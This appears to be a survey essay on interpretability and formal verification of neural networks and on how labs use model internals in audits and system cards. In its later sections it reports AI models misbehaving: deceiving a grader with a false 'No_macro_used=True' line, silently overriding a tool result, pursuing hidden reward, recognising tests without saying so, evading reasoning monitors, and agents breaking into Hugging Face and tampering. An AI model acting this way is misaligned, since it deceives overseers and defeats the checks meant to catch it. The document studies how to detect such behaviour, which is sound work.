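∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

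Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, k is a frequency, and φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each unit has its own value of φ and acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve.

Yip and colleagues used this account and the network's weights to bound the approximation's error without running the network on every pair of numbers. For the network they studied most closely, they proved that the relative error is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. The actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05, so the bounds are loose, but any bound below 1 shows that the account is at least partly right. The bounds apply to how closely the MLP layer follows the integral, so they don't guarantee that the network's sums are right.

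Somebody had to devise each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of many layers. The proof bounds the gap between the model's activations and the rebuilt ones, layer by layer:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + eₗ

Here εₗ is the gap at layer l, Kₗ is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and eₗ is the new error it adds. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10 million after thirty.

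For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bound for the whole model was too loose to be informative, though the bound within a single MLP layer was somewhat informative. Part of the error arose because the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each unit, while several features usually act on a unit together. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. It may therefore be easier to train explanations that suit a proof than to find proofs for existing explanations.

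### Circuits that provably agree with the network

Compact proofs start from a person's account of the mechanism. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier to search for the circuit. They place a copy of the candidate circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and fix the parts outside the circuit at constant values. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that

‖C(x) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in X

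where C(x) and M(x) are the output scores of the circuit and the network, δ is a chosen tolerance, and X contains all sufficiently small changes to a set of images. The search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

The researchers compared this with the usual search, which tests agreement only on sampled images. They used small image networks from the verification literature and selected individual units for the digit task and whole filters for the other tasks.

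| Task | Sampled circuits that agree over all of X | Average parts: sampled, proved | Search time: sampled, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.2 seconds, 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.3 seconds, 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.1 seconds, 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01 seconds, 3 minutes |

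The proved circuits all agree with the network over X because the search rejects any that don't. The informative result is that the sampled circuits rarely agree with it over X, and that they need few extra parts to do so. A circuit can evidently match the network on every sampled image but stop matching it when those images are changed too slightly for a person to notice.

Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits by letting the removed parts take any values that the network could produce on inputs in a region, rather than fixing those parts at zero or their average. Circuits that researchers would have accepted after ablation with zeros or averages passed this test 33% to 63% of the time.

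Requiring both kinds of agreement also helps to keep circuits small. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, adding parts to a circuit that meets both requirements never breaks it. A single pass of removals therefore leaves a circuit from which no further set of parts can be removed without breaking it. Under simple agreement, adding parts can break a circuit. In the researchers' "exclusive or" example, the first part alone computes the right answer, but adding the second part makes the answer wrong.

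This theorem about a circuit can lead to one about the network. No score differs by more than δ between the circuit and the network on any input in X. If somebody also proves that the circuit's top score leads every other score by more than 2δ throughout X, the network must give the same answer as the circuit there. The theorem doesn't show that the network relies on the circuit, since both rival circuits in the "exclusive or" example would satisfy it.

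### A transformer circuit built for proof

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proves that a circuit follows a symbolic program, which serves as the specification. In the main task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani does the checking with a solver, software that either finds a case that violates a claim or proves that none exists.

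Somani began with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, closing quotations and closing brackets, with 128 inputs each. The solver verified circuits with three and six connections. Attention in a larger transformer multiplies activations together, which makes the solver's formulas intractable. For a model at the scale of GPT-2 small, Somani therefore used simpler functions for attention and in the units, and removed the layers that rescale activations. Somani then replaced two attention heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to choose where to attend. The final round of training could change only the weights that carry information through these heads.

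The resulting circuit has three connections. It runs from the token vectors through the first MLP layer and one program head to the output. On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the solver proved four claims in 67 seconds:

- The circuit chooses the same mark as the reference program.
- Irrelevant content does not affect the choice.
- Every connection is necessary for at least some of the prompts.
- The choice stays the same if each number in the final activations changes by up to 0.01.

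Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to check the first claim. The last covers infinitely many activations, and the calculation behind it is short. With only two possible answers, the largest safe change is

ρ = m / Σᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

where m is the margin between the two marks, and u and v are their output weights. A margin of 3 and weight differences that add up to 200 would give 0.015. The smallest value on any of the prompts was just over 0.015.

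The proof covers a circuit in a model that Somani rebuilt to contain it. It doesn't show how the original model closes quotations, or that the rebuilt model depends on the circuit. Before installing the programs, Somani removed the two heads they would replace, and the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The model therefore already had another route to the right answer, which the proof doesn't cover. The restriction on training only prevented new routes from forming.

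Somani first tried to find exact circuits without this rebuilding. For brackets, one candidate was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later candidate reached 255 of 256. The only circuit that got every new prompt right kept all 144 attention heads, which explains very little. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". That could suit a developer designing a new model, but it doesn't help an auditor examining an existing one.

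### Certifying a replacement network

An auditor who reads features from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder is studying a network that stands in for part of the model. Ladner and Althoff asked how far rewording a sentence can make this network depart from the model, and whether the features the auditor reads also change.

They used three levels of rewording. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces all the content words before a chosen target word, and a major one is a language model's rewrite of the sentence. At each layer, they recorded the activations for the paraphrases and drew the smallest box around them. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features overlapped least with those of the original sentence. The overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so lists that share 15 of their 20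 features score 15/25 = 0.6.

| Sparse autoencoder for | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These are averages across layers, and the worst layers scored lower. The leading example asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online, and four of its eight strongest features concern biology. When "somebody" replaced "someone", the researchers could find a point in the box where all four dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features might let the request through. But the search looked between recorded activations, and an actual sentence may not produce that point. The scores are therefore better read as the worst case the search could find than as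 the effect of an ordinary user rewording a request.

Stable features would not be enough by themselves. A replacement network that always showed the same 20 harmless features would score a perfect 1. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure faithfulness. For a transcoder T that stands in for an MLP layer, they look for the smallest δ such that

|MLP(h)ᵢ − T(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every h in the box and every output i

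For a sparse autoencoder, the comparison is between h and its reconstruction. A verifier proves an upper limit on the largest gap between them, and a search for points where the gap is large gives a lower limit. On GPT-2, the largest gap was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. Both limits rose, so the growth is not due only to the verifier becoming less precise.

The researchers then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the possible error over the whole box. This reduced the certified limit by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. The median certified limit on the gap was still large, at about 50, while the box for a typical test sentence extended only about 0.7 from its centre in any direction. The true gap may be well below 50, but the certificate doesn't establish that.

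Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature passes this test if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value. The test is cautious, so more features may stay in the top 20 in practice. Some of the instability may also come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word on 21% of the minor paraphrases. If a model treats two sentences differently, a faithful stand-in should show different features for them. Counting feature changes only where the model's prediction stayed the same would help separate instability in the model from instability in the stand-in.

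Ladner and Althoff proved a limit on the difference between one layer's stand-in and the part of the model it represents, for activations in a particular box. The limit applies to that pair and is checked one layer at a time. A paraphrase that nobody recorded could produce activations outside the box.

To cover the whole model, they propose showing that every output a block can produce from inputs in its box falls inside the next block's box. The present boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2, and enlarging them loosens the certified limits. Gross and colleagues met the same obstacle in a single-layer network, where errors that are small in practice grow quickly when a proof must cover the worst case of how they combine.

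## Examining large deployed models

The language models that companies release are far too large for anyone to prove much about them, so developers judge them on evidence instead, mostly from their behaviour. Analysing a model's internals helps to explain odd results before release and to flag suspicious activity during use. After an incident, it may show why the model acted as it did. Developers publish some of this evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

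### Turning activations into text

An auditor who sees a model do something strange may not know which property to build a probe for, and the Jacobian lens offers only single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that writes a few short paragraphs about any activation. It uses two language models, both made from the model under study:

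1. The researchers run the target model on a text and record the activation h at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers. They rescale it to a length of 1.
2. The first model, the verbaliser, is a full copy of the target. Its prompt asks for a description, and the activation takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes up to about 500 tokens.
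3. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ.
4. The error is ‖h − ĥ‖², and training adjusts both models to reduce it.

The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, with the description as input and h as the right answer. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes the descriptions that led to small errors more likely. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

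1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score does not reward descriptions for being readable or true, so training could produce a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early runs without this preparation, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers also tested for a code by paraphrasing finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor evidently relies on the words' ordinary meaning.

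The researchers acknowledge that the preparation may have introduced a bias. Their prompt asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", so the descriptions may partly reflect Opus 4.5's assumptions about how models work. A score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. In the Jacobian lens experiments, directions that held at most 10% of the variance changed the model's answers, so a description could easily omit something important.

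### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly named the language of the eventual answer and hardly ever named any other.

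The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is good corroboration, because what the descriptions suggested could have been false. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the fault.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been told to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. Attribution graphs supported this account by showing that the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's result.

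Some descriptions in this case also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The attribution graphs can't settle this, because they show where 491 came from but not why the model didn't mention the conflict.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the descriptions to mouse words, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the resulting activations. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but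 the steering worked only about half the time.

### Unspoken awareness of tests

A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, which is harder for developers to spot than a written remark such as "this looks like a test". In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and developers check whether it blackmails him. In one run it did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

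To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model grade the descriptions of their activations. A transcript counted as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned in writing that it was being tested.

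Nobody can observe directly what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should:

- In ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, only 2 of 50 transcripts counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.
- Adding a direction that represents being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- Making the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

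These checks support the claim that the descriptions detect unspoken awareness, but the exact percentages are less reliable. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware, because each transcript has 50 descriptions. The coding sessions suggest a background rate of 4%, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate only slightly above 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary use.

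The measure can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. On the blackmail evaluation, the model wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the measure flagged. A sample of fifty tokens out of several thousand will usually miss a short remark, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside such remarks did not mention a test.

An easier method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. However, the model could then use the whole transcript to reach a conclusion it had not reached at the time, and it might not answer honestly.

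### Results on a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a known fault. Its planted objective, the same as in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, was to exploit the reward-model biases described in made-up documents. An auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

Agents using the autoencoder could find this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. They typically provoked one of the odd habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and found descriptions that labelled it a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

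The benefit depended on what else the agent could use. When it could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the made-up documents, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the general idea.

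The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the planted objective, so it had also been trained on the made-up documents. It might have drawn on what it learned from them instead of reading the information from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to discover the objective, since the knowledge is in the model either way, but it matters if the auditor wants to claim that the model was using that knowledge when it added the chocolate.

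### False details and other errors

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Statements were more often true when they concerned the general subject rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Removing a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference was too noisy to be used to verify individual statements.

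The researchers could establish all this only by comparing the descriptions with the text. That comparison is impossible for statements about what the model believes or plans, so those may be wrong more or less often. Further training did not reduce the share of false statements. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model and might infer things that the activation does not contain.

It might also be unable to describe some of what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that a more mechanical method could detect but the model could not put into words.

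The method also takes a lot of computation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens of output, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine, and may choose the wrong ones.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that their system card includes a score, based on the model's internals, for its awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in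 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model that checks its work more carefully because it recognises a test could count towards the 43%, and so could one that refrains from sabotage for the same reason. Only the second would make the safety tests misleading.

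Anthropic has run an experiment that addresses this question on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A similar figure for Mythos 5.2, alongside a comparison with random directions, would be more useful to a reader of the system card than the 43%.

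OpenAI's newest models raise the same concern. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports among its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects that such monitors will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, though they can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

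OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) relies mainly on evidence that doesn't require explaining the model's internals: fixed sets of tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators deliberately look for failures. OpenAI does use activations in its internal monitoring, however. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. Missed cases matter more than false alarms in this arrangement, because nobody will examine a missed case if the later layers look only at what the probes flag.

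### Activations as evidence after an incident

A transcript may show that a model broke a rule but not whether it did so knowingly. Anthropic ran into this problem while auditing Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are short commands that stand for longer code. It used one anyway, added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program, and gave no written explanation.

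The descriptions of the model's activations contained reasoning about a grader and described the false line as a way to mislead it. The line was therefore probably an attempt at deception, although without the activations it could have been read as a careless mistake.

To test whether descriptions can capture this kind of reasoning, the researchers tried a simpler case with Opus 4.6. They asked for an odd number, but the model could see in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random direction. This result supports the reading of the Mythos Preview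 case only indirectly, because the test used a different model and the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

Investigators of a much larger incident had no such evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better attempts. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations, and METR's investigators could not run the main model involved.

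OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running during this break-in, would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier, so detecting the break-in would not have required activations. But activations might have helped investigators check what the agents wrote about their own motives, at least at a few important moments, though reading all 1,300 transcripts with a natural language autoencoder would have been impractical.

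### How the laboratories changed their aims

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that interpretability would lead to something like a brain scan for AI models that could reveal faults before release. Soon afterwards, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current approaches would not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether or not they looked inside the model. Nanda still considered interpretability worth pursuing as one of several layers of defence.

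*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues in part that absence is hard to prove. An investigator who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. In the discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts they address. The understood part could also carry unwanted behaviour in the exact values of its features, even if every label seemed right.

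In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on practical safety problems. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. It now thinks it would have learned faster by using proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen because success on them would show progress towards the real goal. For example, the team had predicted that probes built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false, which it could not have learned from reconstruction scores.

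One commenter on the announcement objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work with such a plan. Nanda and colleagues accept that more ambitious research might still succeed and don't want everyone to stop doing it.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers also have more real misbehaviour to investigate, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

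The results so far are closer to Nanda's expectations than to Amodei's hope. Reading activations has helped explain several faults that were unclear from transcripts alone. But to rely on a brain scan, a developer would need to know how often it misses faults, and nobody has measured this for faults that arose in ordinary training.

### A verdict that an examiner could sign

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the company's models in a series of numbered claims, each with a stated degree of confidence. One claim is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished model.

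Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss a serious fault one time in five. If their failures are independent, both miss it one time in 25, but if they fail in the same cases, such as whenever the model recognises a test, both still miss it one time in five. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Internal analysis could be valuable even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, because it may fail in different cases.

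An outside examiner could use the same form, with narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence required | Sign? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's activations register being tested more often in these evaluations than in ordinary use | The same measurement on both, with enough ordinary transcripts to estimate false alarms | Yes |
| Suppressing this awareness raised misbehaviour in these tests from 0% to 8% | Repeated runs and a comparison with random directions | Yes |
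| These training examples caused the fault | The fault disappears when the model is retrained without them | Only after retraining |
| This monitor catches 90% of a named kind of cheating | Cases its builders had not seen, with the rate of false alarms | Yes, for similar cases |
| The model believes it is being tested 20% of the time | A measure calibrated against the model's beliefs, which nobody has | No |
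| The model has no hidden trigger | A proof, or a search of every possible input | No |
| The model is honest | An agreed definition and a reliable reading of the model's own judgement | No |

An examiner could also certify an upper limit on how often a recognisable fault occurs. If a method that catches every instance finds none in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, the examiner can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than 0.1% of conversations of that kind. If the method catches only half of all instances, the limit doubles to 0.2%, which would still allow up to 20,000 instances in ten million conversations.

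The verdict should name the exact model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. A finding about how that model represents tests would therefore apply to both, but the rate at which Fable blocks dangerous requests would not apply to Mythos.

A judgement about a deployed model should also state what would lead the examiner to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company once paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from the company's earlier estimate of "very low", citing recently disclosed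 incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
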